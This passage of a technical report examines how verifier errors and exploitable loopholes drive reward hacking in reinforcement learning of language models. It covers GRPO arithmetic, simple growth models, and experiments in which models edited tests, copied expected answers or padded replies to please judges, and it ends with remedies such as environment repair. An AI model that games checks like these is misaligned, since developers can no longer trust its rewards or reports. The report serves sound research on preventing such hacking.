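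The hurried invoice script, which accepts any new entry for $1,240, has an exploitable error. Suppose that out of 100 attempts, five are correct, one invents a supplier and passes, and the script rejects the other 94. An auditor would measure a false-accept rate of about 1%, or one in 95 wrong attempts. But the script accepts every entry with an invented supplier, so as the model learns to make such entries and stops making other mistakes, the false-accept rate rises towards 100% without any change to the script. If the error were random instead, J would stay at about 0.99 and the buyer would have little to worry about.

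Systematic false rejects are usually less dangerous, because the model can learn to avoid them. If the script rejects "Halden Paper Ltd", the model will eventually write "Halden Paper Limited" and lose only some training time. The damage lasts if the verifier rejects every correct approach, or if a worse approach earns a higher reward, as it did for Wright's sales agent.

The effect of an exploitable false accept also depends on whether the behaviour that triggers it conflicts with doing the task properly. If the verifier accepts any reply that begins with a certain polite word, the model can use that word and still do the task. Soon every attempt passes, so GRPO has no differences in reward to learn from and progress stops. If the behaviour does conflict with the task, the success rate can collapse. Egashira and colleagues found that the initial error rate poorly predicted which would happen.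 On arithmetic problems, a verifier that accepted answers slightly too high or too low did less harm than a stricter one that accepted errors in only one direction, which consistently pushed the model that way.

### What one hack earns in GRPO

Take a group of eight rollouts in which one invents a supplier and passes while the other seven fail. The rewards are one 1 and seven 0s, with a mean of 0.125 and a standard deviation of about 0.331. GRPO subtracts the mean from each reward and divides by the standard deviation. The result is the rollout's advantage, which determines how strongly the update raises or lowers its probability:

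**hack: (1 − 0.125) / 0.331 = +2.65**

**each failure: (0 − 0.125) / 0.331 = −0.38**

Some software calculates the standard deviation slightly differently and gets +2.47 and −0.35. In general, if k rollouts out of K pass, each pass has an advantage of √((K − k)/k). For a group of eight:

| Rollouts that pass | Advantage of each pass | Advantage of each failure |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | +2.65 | −0.38 |
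| 2 | +1.73 | −0.58 |
| 4 | +1.00 | −1.00 |
| 7 | +0.38 | −2.65 |
| 8 | 0 | no failures |

Training therefore reinforces the same hack seven times as strongly when it is the only pass as when six correct rollouts also pass. On an easy task, correct rollouts raise the average reward, so a hack scores only slightly above it, whereas on a hard task the hack may be the only rollout that passes.

The model has to produce a hack before training can reinforce it. If each rollout has a 1% chance of being a hack, a group of eight has about an 8% chance of containing at least one, and a group of 64 has a 47% chance. Developers use large groups to find rare correct solutions, but this also makes rare hacks more likely to appear. If a hack occurs only once in 10,000 attempts, but 1,000 tasks from the same vendor share the loophole, the hack will still appear about six times in a single pass through the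 tasks, because 64 rollouts per task add up to 64,000 attempts.

Rad and colleagues point out that this kind of training can't reinforce a response whose probability is exactly zero. The limit applies to honest solutions as much as to hacks, and it explains why a weak model can train safely on a verifier that a stronger model would exploit.

### How a small share of hacks grows

In a simplified model of repeated updates, each response to a task is a correct answer, a hack or a plain failure. Each type's probability grows in proportion to exp(reward × time), where time is the amount of training in arbitrary units, and the probabilities are then rescaled to add up to 100%.

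Suppose 5% of a model's attempts are correct, 1% are hacks and 94% are plain failures. Correct answers and hacks both get a reward of 1, so their shares grow by the same factor, while the failures get no reward and gradually disappear. The ratio of correct answers to hacks stays at five to one, so training tends towards 83% correct answers and 17% hacks. The model becomes much better at the task, but its rate of cheating rises from one attempt in a hundred to one in six.

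On a harder task, where 1% of answers are still hacks but only 0.5% are correct, training tends towards 33% correct answers and 67% hacks. Hacks end up with a larger share than before because correct answers are rarer at the start, even though the loophole is no easier to find.

Sampling from the original model until the verifier accepts an answer would give these same final shares. *When the Reward Suite Is Leaky* cites earlier work showing that false accepts limit how well that method can perform, no matter how much compute it uses. In the simplified model, RL has the same limit.

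The outcome is worse if the verifier also rejects some correct work. Suppose it accepts every hack but only 80% of correct answers, chosen at random. Starting again from 5% correct and 1% hacks, the model predicts:

| Training time | Correct | Hacks | Average reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 5% | 1% | 0.05 |
| 4 | 45% | 20% | 0.56 |
| 6 | 55% | 37% | 0.80 |
| 8 | 49% | 49% | 0.89 |
| 15 | 20% | 80% | 0.96 |

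Correct answers increase until about time 6 and then decline, while the reward keeps rising. Hacks eventually replace correct answers completely, because hacks earn 1 and correct answers earn 0.8. On the harder task this happens sooner, and correct answers never exceed about 11%. Without a loophole, random false rejects would only slow training, but when a reliable hack is available, they make correct answers earn less than the hack.

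The larger the hack's advantage, the sooner hacks outnumber correct answers. If the verifier rejected only 1% of correct answers, this would not happen until about time 161, although plain failures would almost vanish by time 8. A developer who stopped training at time 20 would see about 80% correct answers and 20% hacks, and might never learn that further training would make hacks the majority.

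Honest attempts almost always fail when the tests are as unfair as some of those OpenAI audited. If such a task also has a loophole, hacks are almost the only attempts that receive any reward. In the simplified model, their share of all attempts rises from 1% to half by time 4.6 and then towards 100%. The combination is worse than either fault alone, which an auditor who counts unfair tests and weak tests separately will miss.

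Experiments have found that shortcuts are a bigger problem on harder tasks. *LLMs Gaming Verifiers* (Helff, Delfosse and colleagues, 2026) reports 40 shortcuts on the easier half of a set of logic puzzles and 458 on the harder half. *Online Environment Repair for Coding Agents* (Lu, Mao and colleagues, 2026) reports that shortcuts beat genuine attempts earliest on hard programming tasks. Buyers who want tasks that a model solves only once or twice in sixteen attempts are therefore choosing tasks where a loophole does the most damage.

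### How the simplified model compares with published theory

The simplified model treats one task in isolation, with three fixed types of response and a verifier that never changes. It leaves out chance, the discovery of new strategies, skills that carry over between tasks, and limits on how far the trained model may move from its starting point. Recent papers address several of these omissions.

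*Wrong the Same Way* (Li, Pandey and Chen, 2026) states the constant-ratio result in general form: under exponential updates, responses with equal rewards keep their original odds relative to one another. It compares training to a filter that removes what the verifier rejects without changing the mix of what it accepts. The result supports both the 83/17 and the 33/67 outcomes.

It also shows how to include a limit on how much the model changes. Developers often subtract a penalty based on the KL divergence, which measures how far the model's probabilities have moved from their starting values. With a penalty of strength β, the best compromise between reward and penalty has the same exponential form, with 1/β in place of time. In the example with 20% false rejects, a penalty of 1/6 would hold the model at the row for time 6, with 55% correct answers and 37% hacks. A stronger penalty would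 permit fewer hacks but also fewer correct answers, and it wouldn't change which of them the verifier rewards more.

Ordinary gradient updates behave somewhat differently from the exponential model, because they reinforce a common response more often than a rare one. *Verifier Errors in RLVR* (Moya, Thornley and Lin, 2026) works through a case with one correct response, one hack and one failure. (RLVR stands for reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, meaning rewards from automatic checks.) If the verifier accepts all correct work, the hacks' share of passes grows only when hacks are already more common than correct answers. That share therefore shrinks if training starts from 5% correct answers and 1% hacks, but grows if it starts from 0.5% and 1%. Rad and colleagues find the same winner-take-all pattern among equally rewarded responses. So instead of the exponential model's 83/17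 and 33/67 splits between correct answers and hacks, plain gradient training would tend towards nearly all correct answers on the easier task and nearly all hacks on the harder one. The exponential model gets the direction right but understates how much the starting point matters.

Real models can also depart from this rule, because different responses draw on the same skills. Moya and colleagues show that two forces determine whether the hacks' share grows. The first is that hacks reinforce themselves in proportion to their existing share of passes. The second, which they call leakage, occurs when learning to prefer correct answers over failures helps hacks even more than it helps correct answers. For example, a model that often gives up before entering anything must learn to copy the amount from the invoice. That skill is only part of a correct entry, but it is all the hurried script requires.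 Learning to look up suppliers would have the opposite effect.

Leakage can let hacks overtake correct work even when they start out less common. In one of the paper's simulations, correct work increased throughout when hacks made up 10% of passes at the start. When hacks started at 30%, correct work increased and then declined, and when they started at 50%, it declined from the beginning.

The paper also shows that reward rises while correct work declines exactly when the correct work lost as hacks make up a larger share of the passes exceeds the correct work gained from having more passes. In the simplified model with equal rewards, the mix of hacks and correct work among the passes never shifts, so correct work never declines, even as hacks rise from 1% to 17%. With 20% false rejects, correct work starts to decline around time 6. Moya and colleagues' main results assume no false rejects,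 so they don't directly cover this second example, although the paper notes that false rejects are another way correct work can decline.

### One loophole in many tasks

A real model trains on thousands of tasks at once, and what it learns on one affects its behaviour on the others. Suppose it has a habit of inventing suppliers. Let u be the share of tasks whose verifiers accept this, and V the model's average pass rate. Ignoring GRPO's division by the standard deviation, an invented supplier gets an advantage of 1 − V where the verifier accepts it and −V where the verifier rejects it. The average over all tasks is

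**u(1 − V) − (1 − u)V = u − V**

The habit therefore grows if the share of tasks that accept it is larger than the model's pass rate. If the pass rate is 40% and only 5% of the scripts are hurried, the average is −0.35, and the careful scripts train the model out of the habit. If 60% are hurried, the average is +0.20 and the habit spreads. If the pass rate then rises to 70%, the average falls to −0.10 and training discourages the habit again.

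This is a simple case of a result by Li, Pandey and Chen. The simple case assumes that the model invents suppliers equally often on every task and that what it learns on one task carries over equally to all the others. Li and colleagues tested the idea on a tiny model with 64 multiplication problems, each with a verifier that accepted the right answer and one wrong one. At the start, about 13% of the accepted answers were hacks. When every problem had a different accepted wrong answer, that share fell to 2.5%. When all 64 problems had the same one, the share ended at 16% on average, although runs varied widely and whether it rose or fell depended on the learning rate. The difference vanished when each problem had its own copy of the parameters, which confirms that sharing parameters caused it.

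The number of defects in a delivery is therefore a poor measure of their harm. A vendor that uses one faulty template for 600 scripts may cause much more hacking than one whose 600 faults are all different. In the multiplication experiment, two repairs that removed the same number of verifier errors led to true accuracies up to 38 percentage points apart. Careful tasks from one vendor may also protect a model against another vendor's mistakes, but only if the model can't tell the two vendors' tasks apart. Otherwise, it can learn to cheat only on the other vendor's hurried scripts.

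### Why a fixed dataset is different

The share of errors in a fixed dataset stays the same throughout training. If 100 of 10,000 written answers are wrong, the error rate is 1% on both the first pass and the tenth. The model may still generalize badly from those 100 answers.

In RL, the model produces its own training samples, and each update changes what it will try next, so an error that begins as a small part of the training material can become most of it. In the example with 20% false rejects, hacks make up 20% of the rewarded attempts at the start, 45% at time 6 and 83% at time 15.

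Some developers combine the two methods by training a model to imitate attempts that passed, as SWE-smith did. One round of this produces a fixed dataset, but repeating it on the model's new attempts carries much the same risk as RL. With the same starting shares and false rejects, 20% of the attempts accepted in the first round would be hacks. If the model learned to imitate the accepted attempts perfectly each time, hacks would outnumber correct answers after eight rounds.

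### Reward models and over-optimization

Reward models and model judges often give scores on a scale, so a response can gain by looking slightly better than it is. In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022), Leo Gao, John Schulman and Jacob Hilton used a large reward model in place of human raters, which let them calculate the "true" score of any response. They then trained smaller reward models on its ratings. As they optimized responses against a smaller model, its score kept rising, while the true score rose at first and then fell.

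They expressed the true score in terms of d, the square root of the KL divergence from the starting model. When they picked the best of many sampled replies, it followed

**true score = d(α − βd)**

where α measures the initial benefit and β the damage from further optimization. If α = 1 and β = 0.25, the true score peaks at d = 2 and is back where it started at d = 4. For RL, the curve was d(α − β log d). Larger reward models and more ratings delayed the decline.

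Suppose each reply's score is its true quality plus an unrelated random error, and both follow bell curves of the same width. On average, half of the amount by which a high score exceeds the average reflects true quality. Selecting more strongly for high scores therefore still improves the replies, but only half as much as the scores rise. If a few errors are extreme, strong selection mostly picks the replies with those errors, and the improvement can disappear. Quality falls below where it started only if the errors are exploitable, meaning that some kind of bad reply consistently gets high scores.

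*Checking the Checkers* describes model judges that approve an answer consisting of a single colon. In one training run against a judge that over-rewarded stock opening phrases, 94% of the outputs became "Thought Process:". Process reward models, which score each step of a model's reasoning, can also reward style. In one experiment, rephrasing the responses removed 43% of the gain in reward.

A model can take time to find a weakness. Researchers planted eight biases in judges, and models in training exploited six of them after 68 to 478 steps. The biases least related to the task took longest to exploit. A short trial run could therefore miss a problem that a full run would reveal.

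Rubrics, which vendors now sell in large numbers, can fail because the judge misapplies them or because they leave something out. In a study of medical rubrics, of the criteria that a weak judge newly marked as met, the share that were wrong rose from 39% to 65% during training. A stronger judge showed no such trend, but even a good judge can't make up for a rubric that rewards the wrong things. When other judges compared the responses without a rubric, they preferred those from the untrained model on 78% of prompts.

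A judge's accuracy on a fixed test only roughly predicts its value in training. *Checking the Checkers* reports that training with a checklist judge produced better models than training with specialized reward models, even though the reward models were more accurate on a standard test. A process reward model that had withstood deliberate attacks was hacked once RL began.

### What training records can't reveal

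No practical verifier will be perfect, and a mathematical result gives reason to expect some opening for hacking. *Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* (2026) restates a 2022 theorem by Joar Skalse and colleagues about models whose behaviour can vary continuously. For these models, some change in behaviour will raise a substitute reward and lower the true reward, unless the substitute ranks all behaviours exactly as the true reward does or scores them all equally. If a model has only a finite number of possible behaviours, a substitute without this flaw can exist. The theorem does not prove that training will find the harmful change.

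Developers can't tell from the rewards alone whether a model is reward hacking. Moya and colleagues compare two situations with the same model, tasks and verifier. Every accepted response is correct in one, while some are reward hacks in the other. The verifier gives the same rewards in both, so training proceeds identically and leaves identical records. A monitor that relies only on which responses the verifier accepts can't distinguish them. The developer needs outside information, such as a second check or a person who can recognize a correct response.

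Such checks cost money, and the GRPO arithmetic suggests starting with the groups that have the fewest passes, because a hack gains most when few other attempts succeed. *Audit Where Hacks Pay* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2026) takes this approach and also shows that marking a hack as a failure isn't enough. If the only pass in a group of eight is a hack and the developer changes its reward to 0, all eight rewards are equal and the model learns nothing from the group. Changing it to −1 reverses the advantages, to −2.65 for the hack and +0.38 for the others.

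In programming experiments, this combination brought hacking close to zero. Random checks with the same penalty did not, even though they used about twice as many labels. The method requires a stronger check that the model can't also exploit. For code, that can be a fuller set of tests, but a legal memo may need review by another lawyer.

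## Controlled training experiments

The theory predicts that random errors mostly slow training, while errors a model can trigger may come to dominate training. Researchers test this by training copies of one model and changing only the rewards, the verifier or the examples the model saw beforehand. Most use small open models, which are cheap enough to train many times.

### Random and wrong rewards

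One well-known result seems to suggest that a verifier's accuracy hardly matters. In *Spurious Rewards* (2025), Rulin Shao and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B, a small mathematics model from Alibaba, and tested it on MATH-500, a set of 500 competition problems. Its score rose by 29.1 percentage points with accurate rewards, 24.1 with rewards for matching an incorrect answer, and 21.4 with random rewards.

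Random rewards carry no information about which answers are right, so the model can't have learned new mathematics from them. But it already had a useful habit of reasoning by writing out computer code, even though it couldn't run the code. It did this in about 65% of its answers before training and more than 90% afterward. The habit is distinctive of Qwen2.5-Math, and the same rewards often failed to help models from the Llama 3 and OLMo 2 families.

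*When the Reward Suite Is Leaky* attributes the gains to a bias in the way GRPO limits its updates. If one update can change a word's probability by at most a fifth, a word at 10% can rise to 12% or fall to 8%. A word at 90% can fall to 72%, but it can never reach its upper limit of 108%. Random rewards push each word up about as often as down. The limit blocks some pushes in both directions for the rare word but only downward pushes for the common one, so common words tend to become more common. If a model's most common habits are also its best, its score improves. *Exploration vs Exploitation* (2025) likewise argues that random rewards mainly change how widely a model spreads its choices, and warns that narrowing those choices can leave the model with a poor solution.

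Qwen's training data may also have included the test. *Exploration vs Exploitation* notes that the model's technical report acknowledges this possibility. In *Reasoning or Memorization?* (2025), Mingqi Wu and colleagues generated arithmetic problems that couldn't have been in that data, and only accurate rewards produced steady improvement on them.

Memory of the test probably isn't the whole explanation. *Probe with Participation Trophies* (2026) describes coin-toss training on strings of random tokens, which contain no problems to remember. The outcome for OLMo-2 depended sharply on whether the string came with an instruction to solve a math problem, and Qwen2.5-7B and Llama-3.1-8B showed the same pattern. The paper suggests that a prompt can bring out useful behaviour the model already has, and some random updates then reinforce it.

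Given these results, if a model improves after training on a vendor's 2,000 invoice tasks, that doesn't show that the verifiers were accurate. A better test would also train a copy of the original model on the same tasks with random rewards and compare the two.

### How much noise a model can tolerate

Other researchers start with a reliable checker and corrupt a known share of its verdicts. *Checking the Checkers* collects their results:

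| Model or task | Change to the rewards | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B on MATH-500 | Verdicts reversed on 40% of questions | 72.0%, against 75.9% with clean rewards |
| Llama-3.1-8B | Verdicts reversed on 30% of questions | Collapse |
| Programming | Verdicts reversed for up to 15% of whole groups | Within 2 points of the clean run |
| Programming | Verdicts reversed for 10% of single rollouts | 3.0 to 4.7 points lower |
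| MATH-500 | All answer keys replaced with the model's own wrong answers | 9.0 points lower |

Reversing single verdicts does more harm than reversing whole groups, probably because GRPO scores each rollout relative to its group. If all eight rollouts of a task fail and the checker reverses every verdict, all eight rewards are equal and the model learns nothing. If it reverses only one, that failure is treated as the group's only success and gets an advantage of +2.65. With a 10% error rate, 57% of groups of eight would contain at least one reversed verdict.

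Training with supposedly all-wrong answer keys lowered the score by only 9 points, which the 16.4% of "wrong" answers that were actually right helps explain. In these cases, either the original key was incomplete or the checker had failed to recognize an equivalent answer.

Random noise can still lower scores sharply. In El Mansouri's experiments, which *Checking the Checkers* also describes, the drop ranged from 0.2 to 30.7 points depending on the model. Restoring GRPO's usual limit on updates, which those runs had left out, recovered about 6 points. In another experiment, a noisy reward cut Llama-3.2-3B's score on a general science test from 73.9% to 43.9%. False rejects by real checkers seem to do moderate damage. Correcting those made by one rule-based checker raised the final score from 51.8% to 54.5%.

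### Errors that a model can trigger

A model that copes well with random verifier errors can fail completely when it can trigger the errors itself. In the arithmetic experiments by Egashira and colleagues, a model trained with an accurate verifier reached 85.6% accuracy. When the verifier also accepted wrong answers containing the word "python", accuracy fell to 0.6%. When it instead accepted wrong answers that opened with "Certainly", accuracy levelled off at 64.3%. The model did not learn to exploit a loophole that worked only half the time, presumably because correct answers earned more reward.

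Helff and colleagues tested a less artificial loophole. In their puzzles, a model reads descriptions of trains and must find a rule that separates eastbound trains from westbound ones, such as "a train is eastbound if it has a red car". A weak verifier checks only whether the answer puts each train in the right group, so a model can pass by listing the eastbound trains by name. A strict verifier renames all the trains and cars before it tests the answer, so a list of the old names fails but the red-car rule still works.

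The team trained two identical models, one with each verifier. With the weak verifier, the reward began to diverge from the strict score at about step 250, and the gap reached 3.5 points out of 10 by step 500. With the strict verifier, the gap stayed close to zero. Because only the verifier differed, this is good evidence that the weak check caused the cheating, although the experiment covered just one kind of puzzle.

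### Tencent's repair experiment

Lu and colleagues at Tencent ran the most detailed experiment on exploitable verifiers. They trained Qwen3-4B on 256 code repositories that all had loopholes. In some, the model could edit the tests. In others, it could read the expected answers from a file or make its output compare as equal to any value. Training lasted 160 GRPO steps, with 16 rollouts for each of 16 tasks per step, or 40,960 rollouts in total.

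At the start, the model hacked none of the 120 tasks held out of training. In the untreated run, hacking stayed rare for about 50 steps and then rose quickly. The team defined onset as the point when the ten-step average hacking rate reached 20% and then stayed above 10%, which happened at step 72. By the end, 83% of attempts at the held-out tasks were hacks. The model also used a kind of loophole it had never met in training, a hidden folder of old test answers, in about half of its attempts at those tasks.

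In the treated run, automatic checks examined every passing attempt for signs of cheating, such as an edited test or an answer that failed when rerun on a clean system. When they found one, a larger model, Qwen3-32B, proposed a repair to the environment. The training software accepted the repair only if it left the instructions unchanged, blocked the hack, and still let a known correct solution and earlier honest attempts pass. The software then copied each accepted repair to other tasks with the same weakness, so 11 original repairs secured all 256 tasks.

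The team compared this with several other treatments. Pass@8 here counts only solutions that were really correct.

| Treatment | Hacking during training | Hacking on held-out tasks | Held-out pass@8 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting model | – | 0% | 24.2% |
| None | 36.9% | 83.0% | 21.7% |
| Penalty for moving far from the starting model | 30.5% | 79.4% | 22.5% |
| Remove tasks with suspicious attempts | 44.6% | 89.4% | 21.7% |
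| No reward for suspicious attempts | 0.14% | 0% | 38.3% |
| Repair before training, task by task | 37.2% | 84.7% | 20.8% |
| Repair before training, copied to similar tasks | 0.05% | 0.3% | 41.7% |
| Repair during training, copied to similar tasks | 0.06% | 0% | 46.7% |

The untreated model lost nearly all the benefit of training because it hacked. Its pass@8 fell by 2.5 points, or three tasks out of 120, which is too small a drop to show that the model got worse at programming. But it didn't improve over 40,960 attempts, while the model trained in the repaired environments nearly doubled its pass@8.

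Removing suspicious tasks, a common response to reward hacking, made it worse. By step 55 the software had removed 251 of the 256 tasks, and hacking then surged in the remaining five. False alarms contribute to the removals. If a detector wrongly flags 5% of honest attempts, a task with 16 honest attempts has a 56% chance of removal each time it comes up. Withholding the reward from suspicious attempts worked much better, although the same detector also denied rewards to honest programs that ran too slowly. Training against a monitor can also teach a model to hide its cheating.

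Before training, the repair model found and fixed only nine tasks by working through them one by one. When the team copied repairs to similar tasks, also before training, it secured 192, and hacking almost disappeared even though the other 64 tasks still had loopholes. This fits the earlier calculation, in which a habit spreads only if enough tasks reward it. A vendor may be able to prevent most of the damage without finding every loophole. Repairing tasks during training led to a pass@8 that was 5 points higher, but that is a difference of only six tasks, so it is weak evidence that this method is better than thorough repair beforehand.

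Late repairs were much less effective. The team began repairing the environments of a model that had already learned to hack. Successful hacks in training fell from 88.3% to zero within two steps because the old tricks no longer passed. After 80 steps, however, the model still hacked 85.7% of the time on unrepaired held-out tasks. A developer who discovers a loophole after a long run may have to retrain the model as well as fix the task.

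Most of these loopholes involve files that a well-built environment would lock, so the team also tested 32 tasks whose only weakness was having just two or three test cases. The model invented formulas that happened to fit the examples. One task asked for the largest common divisor obtainable from a given number, and the examples used 3 and 7, for which the answer is 1. The model returned 1 for every number of the same form, which is wrong for 15. Over 60 steps, 22.3% of attempts were hacks, and adding better test cases during training cut this to 2.1%. Pass@8 on the held-out tasks rose only from 31.7% to 35.0%, a gain of four tasks, so the benefit to real skill was small or absent in this short run.

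Before RL began, Lu and colleagues trained the model on 11,000 examples, 3,000 of which showed hacking. The model didn't hack the held-out tasks at first, but it had seen how to. Every training task also had a loophole, and the team ran each treatment only once. The experiment shows how fast hacking can spread under conditions that favour it and which remedies stop it, but not how often hacking would spread with a vendor's ordinary tasks.

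### A few bad examples

*Countdown-Code* (Khalifa, Khan and colleagues, 2026) describes a cheaper experiment on how much prior exposure a model needs. The task is the arithmetic game Countdown, in which a player combines given numbers to reach a target. The model can edit both the file for its solution and the file containing the test. It can find the right expression, change the target to something easier, or rewrite the test so that it always passes. The researchers can calculate the true answer exactly, so they know which passes are hacks.

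They first trained eight models with RL alone. Two learned to hack, while the other six had the same opportunity but improved at the game instead.

The researchers then took the six models that hadn't hacked and trained them on worked examples from OpenAI's o4-mini before RL. They kept every example that passed the test, which is normal practice. But o4-mini sometimes cheated when it couldn't find a solution, so about 1.2% of the 15,599 examples, or fewer than 200, were hacks. During the RL that followed, hacking peaked at 80 to 90% of attempts for Qwen2.5-7B and Qwen3-8B. Llama-3.1-8B still didn't hack, and some smaller models hacked in fewer than 20% of attempts.

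After the team removed the hacks from the examples, Qwen2.5-7B hardly hacked at all during the same RL training. It solved about 78% of the games honestly, more than under any other remedy the team tried. This is strong evidence that the bad examples caused the hacking in that model. It also points to a gap in quality control, because an inspector who keeps every example that passes will keep the hacks too.

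The share of bad examples seems to matter more than their number. After training on 2,000 examples, 100 of them hacks, Llama-3.2-3B went on to hack about 80% of the time. It had stayed below 20% after training on the larger set, which had nearly twice as many hacks but far more honest examples. In *Right in the Right Way* (2026), another team used the same game with hacks in 10% of the examples, and a model trained with ordinary RL again quickly learned to exploit the test. Adding a second reward for resembling the examples as a whole nearly eliminated the hacking, since most of the examples were honest.

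The hacking also carried over to other programming problems. On HumanEval, a set of short exercises, 3% of Qwen2.5-7B's passing solutions were hacks before any of this training and 38% were afterwards. The model couldn't edit the HumanEval tests, so it copied the expected answers from the visible ones.

These results make the errors in public training sets look more serious. In Rajan's audit, 6.9% of the SWE-smith fixes examined were judged wrong, well above 1.2%. But the rates aren't directly comparable, because most of those wrong fixes were apparently honest mistakes, whereas all of o4-mini's bad examples showed a trick that worked on every task.

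### Hacks that start out rare

A model doesn't always need examples of a hack to learn it. *Systematic Reward Hacking and Prime Sprints* reports experiments on models with about a billion parameters. Each experiment cost less than a dollar and took less than half an hour. The model was asked to write prose that followed certain rules, and the reward included a hidden bonus for using an unrelated word such as "silver". RL increased the use of even those words that the model had almost never used before training, though this took longer. How often the model used a word before training helped predict when the hack would emerge.

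Tasks of moderate difficulty were the most resistant to hacking, because the model could still earn more reward by following the rules. When the rules were too hard to follow, the hidden word became the main way to gain reward. Telling the model not to hack sometimes made it hack more.

A model can add the word "silver" and still do its task, so this loophole is closer to the one for "Certainly" than to an invented supplier on an invoice. Adding the word also earns a reward every time. The experiments support the prediction that rarity alone gives no protection, but they don't show how quickly a model would find a trick that takes several steps.

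### Two experiments with little amplification

EleutherAI, a nonprofit research group, tried to produce reward hacking and mostly failed. Its *Investigating reward hacking* describes about 750 coding problems with 26 kinds of exploit, ranging from adding a particular comment to altering the inputs the verifier uses to calculate the right answers. Each problem included a hint from which a model could in principle work out the exploit.

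The team trained Qwen 3 models with 8 and 14 billion parameters in many ways. Hacking grew very slowly or not at all unless the models were instructed to hack. In one run, the gap between the weak verifier's rewards and a secure verifier's grew one-fifth as fast as the reward, and part of that gap came from honest programs with bugs that the weak tests missed.

A follow-up suggests that the models lacked the tendency to hack more than the ability. The team trained Qwen 3 32B and OpenAI's GPT-OSS 20B on 371 examples covering half of the exploit types, then tested them on the other half. When told to look for exploits, both succeeded about 35% of the time. Without that instruction, GPT-OSS still hacked in about 25% of cases, but Qwen did so in fewer than 5%.

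The second negative result comes from *When the Reward Suite Is Leaky*, which ran an experiment Rajan had called for. It used MBPP, a collection of short Python exercises with about three tests each. One group of runs used those tests as the verifier, while the other used a separate set of about 105 tests per exercise. Everything else was the same: the model (Qwen2.5-Coder-1.5B), the 250 training exercises, the 400 steps and the five random seeds. The plan for the main comparison was fixed before the results existed.

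The weak tests raised the training reward by 8.37 points compared with the stronger ones, but the models trained with the stronger tests scored only 0.20 points higher on new exercises. The true difference on new exercises is probably no more than 0.75 points.

The weak tests rewarded some wrong programs. On exercises where a check before training had found weak tests, 45.9% of rewarded attempts failed the stronger tests, compared with 2.1% on other exercises. An audit found that about half of all rewarded attempts that failed the stronger tests were wrong, while most of the others failed because of faults in the stronger tests. In about 12% of the groups with at least one rewarded attempt, every rewarded attempt failed the stronger tests, so GRPO reinforced only attempts that failed them.

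Even so, the share of false accepts didn't grow. Another experiment, with two other small models, doubled the training to 800 steps and found no growth either, although for one of them it could easily have missed a rise of four points. The weak tests let through mistakes that the untrained models had already been making, but they didn't offer a single trick that the models could use repeatedly. The paper found no sign of deliberate tricks, and on the exercise with the most persistent false accepts, all 55 programs that the audit confirmed as wrong were different from one another.

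### What stronger tests add

*Arctic-SWE* (Liu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) found a larger benefit from better tests. The researchers started with 17,861 programming tasks that had passed the usual check, in which the tests must fail on the faulty code and pass on the reference solution. On 5,351 (30%) of them, a plausible wrong fix still earned full reward. The researchers strengthened the tests for most of these tasks, then trained two copies of Qwen3.5-4B on the same 4,889 tasks, one with the old tests and one with the new.

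The copy with stronger tests was ahead at every point of comparison. It solved 59.1% of problems in SWE-bench Verified after 200 steps, while the other copy never got above 55.5% in 350 steps. A developer who looked only at training results would have preferred the weaker tests. The software retired a task once all eight attempts passed, and by step 250 it had retired 40.9% of the tasks with weak tests but 29.0% of those with strong ones.

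The copy with weak tests still improved. The original model solved 47.4% of the problems, so training on tasks that were all hackable added about 8 points, more than two thirds of the gain from the repaired versions. In the formula for net useful output, these defective tasks had a positive value, though a lower one than sound tasks, and a buyer who threw them all away would have lost useful training material. In Tencent's experiment, by contrast, a set of hackable tasks added nothing. The harm from a defective task, h, can therefore differ even in sign between two sets that would look the same in an audit.

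The *Arctic-SWE* result also helps explain the tiny difference on MBPP. Training on MBPP improved performance on its held-out exercises by only 2.3 to 2.9 points with either set of tests, so the quality of the tests could make little difference. Liu and colleagues' model gained nearly 12 points with the stronger tests, so weaker tests could reduce its gain by much more. Their tasks are also longer, and all of them had weak tests, compared with 77 of the 250 MBPP exercises. However, most of their comparisons use a single run per condition, so chance may account for part of the 3.6-point gap.

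Some false accepts come from the developer's own software, so a developer that blames its vendors for poor results may be wrong. Programs that run coding agents often correct a badly written command and let the attempt continue. If the attempt then succeeds, training also rewards the bad command. With one public training recipe, Liu and colleagues saw performance collapse by the eleventh pass through a set of 160 tasks. After they fixed this and several other technical problems, the model reached 62.0% on SWE-bench Verified using 3,606 public tasks with their original tests. A larger, cleaned collection raised this to 65.0%, but both models scored 38.3% on the first version of SWE-Bench Pro.

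### Why the results differ

| Experiment | Hacks shown before RL | Loopholes | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lu and colleagues | 3,000 of 11,000 examples | A few tricks that work on many tasks | 83% hacking on new tasks |
| Khalifa and colleagues, RL alone | None | The same tricks work on every task | 2 of 8 models hack |
| Khalifa and colleagues, after examples | About 1.2% of 15,599 | The same tricks work on every task | 2 of the other 6 hack heavily |
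| EleutherAI | None | 26 kinds, some difficult | Little or no hacking |
| *When the Reward Suite Is Leaky* | None | Different gaps in each task's tests | No growth in false accepts |

Prior exposure to bad examples probably explains much of the contrast between Tencent's result and EleutherAI's, since both teams used models from the Qwen 3 family. Khalifa and colleagues' experiment supports this, because removing only the bad examples prevented the hacking. But exposure isn't necessary for hacking, since two of their models hacked without it, as did the models that learned to write "silver".

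The ease of the exploit also matters. Rewriting one test file works in every game of Countdown, so each success makes the same action more likely on the next task, whereas a bug that happens to pass three tests on one MBPP exercise is useless on another. Most of EleutherAI's models would have had to work out different exploits for different groups of problems from only a hint.

More capable models find more exploits, but models don't always use the exploits they can find. EleutherAI found that Llama models were much worse than Qwen at finding exploits when asked, while Qwen could find them but usually didn't. In Helff and colleagues' puzzles, GPT-5-mini used no shortcuts at its lowest reasoning-effort setting, 32 at the middle setting and 84 at the highest. These puzzle results come from a finished model rather than a training experiment, but they suggest that a trial with a small model,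 or one that does little reasoning, could miss loopholes that a stronger model would use.

The evidence on difficulty is less consistent. Lu and colleagues found that early hacking emerged 2.4 times faster on hard tasks than on easy ones, as the theory predicts. By contrast, *Exploring Data Scaling Trends and Effects in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Shen, Liu and colleagues, 2025) recommends choosing challenging prompts because they are less prone to hacking. That study used a mixture of automatic checks and model judges, which may have different loopholes. The "silver" experiments suggest a possible compromise, which is to use tasks hard enough that the model keeps learning but not so hard that cheating is the only way to earn a reward.

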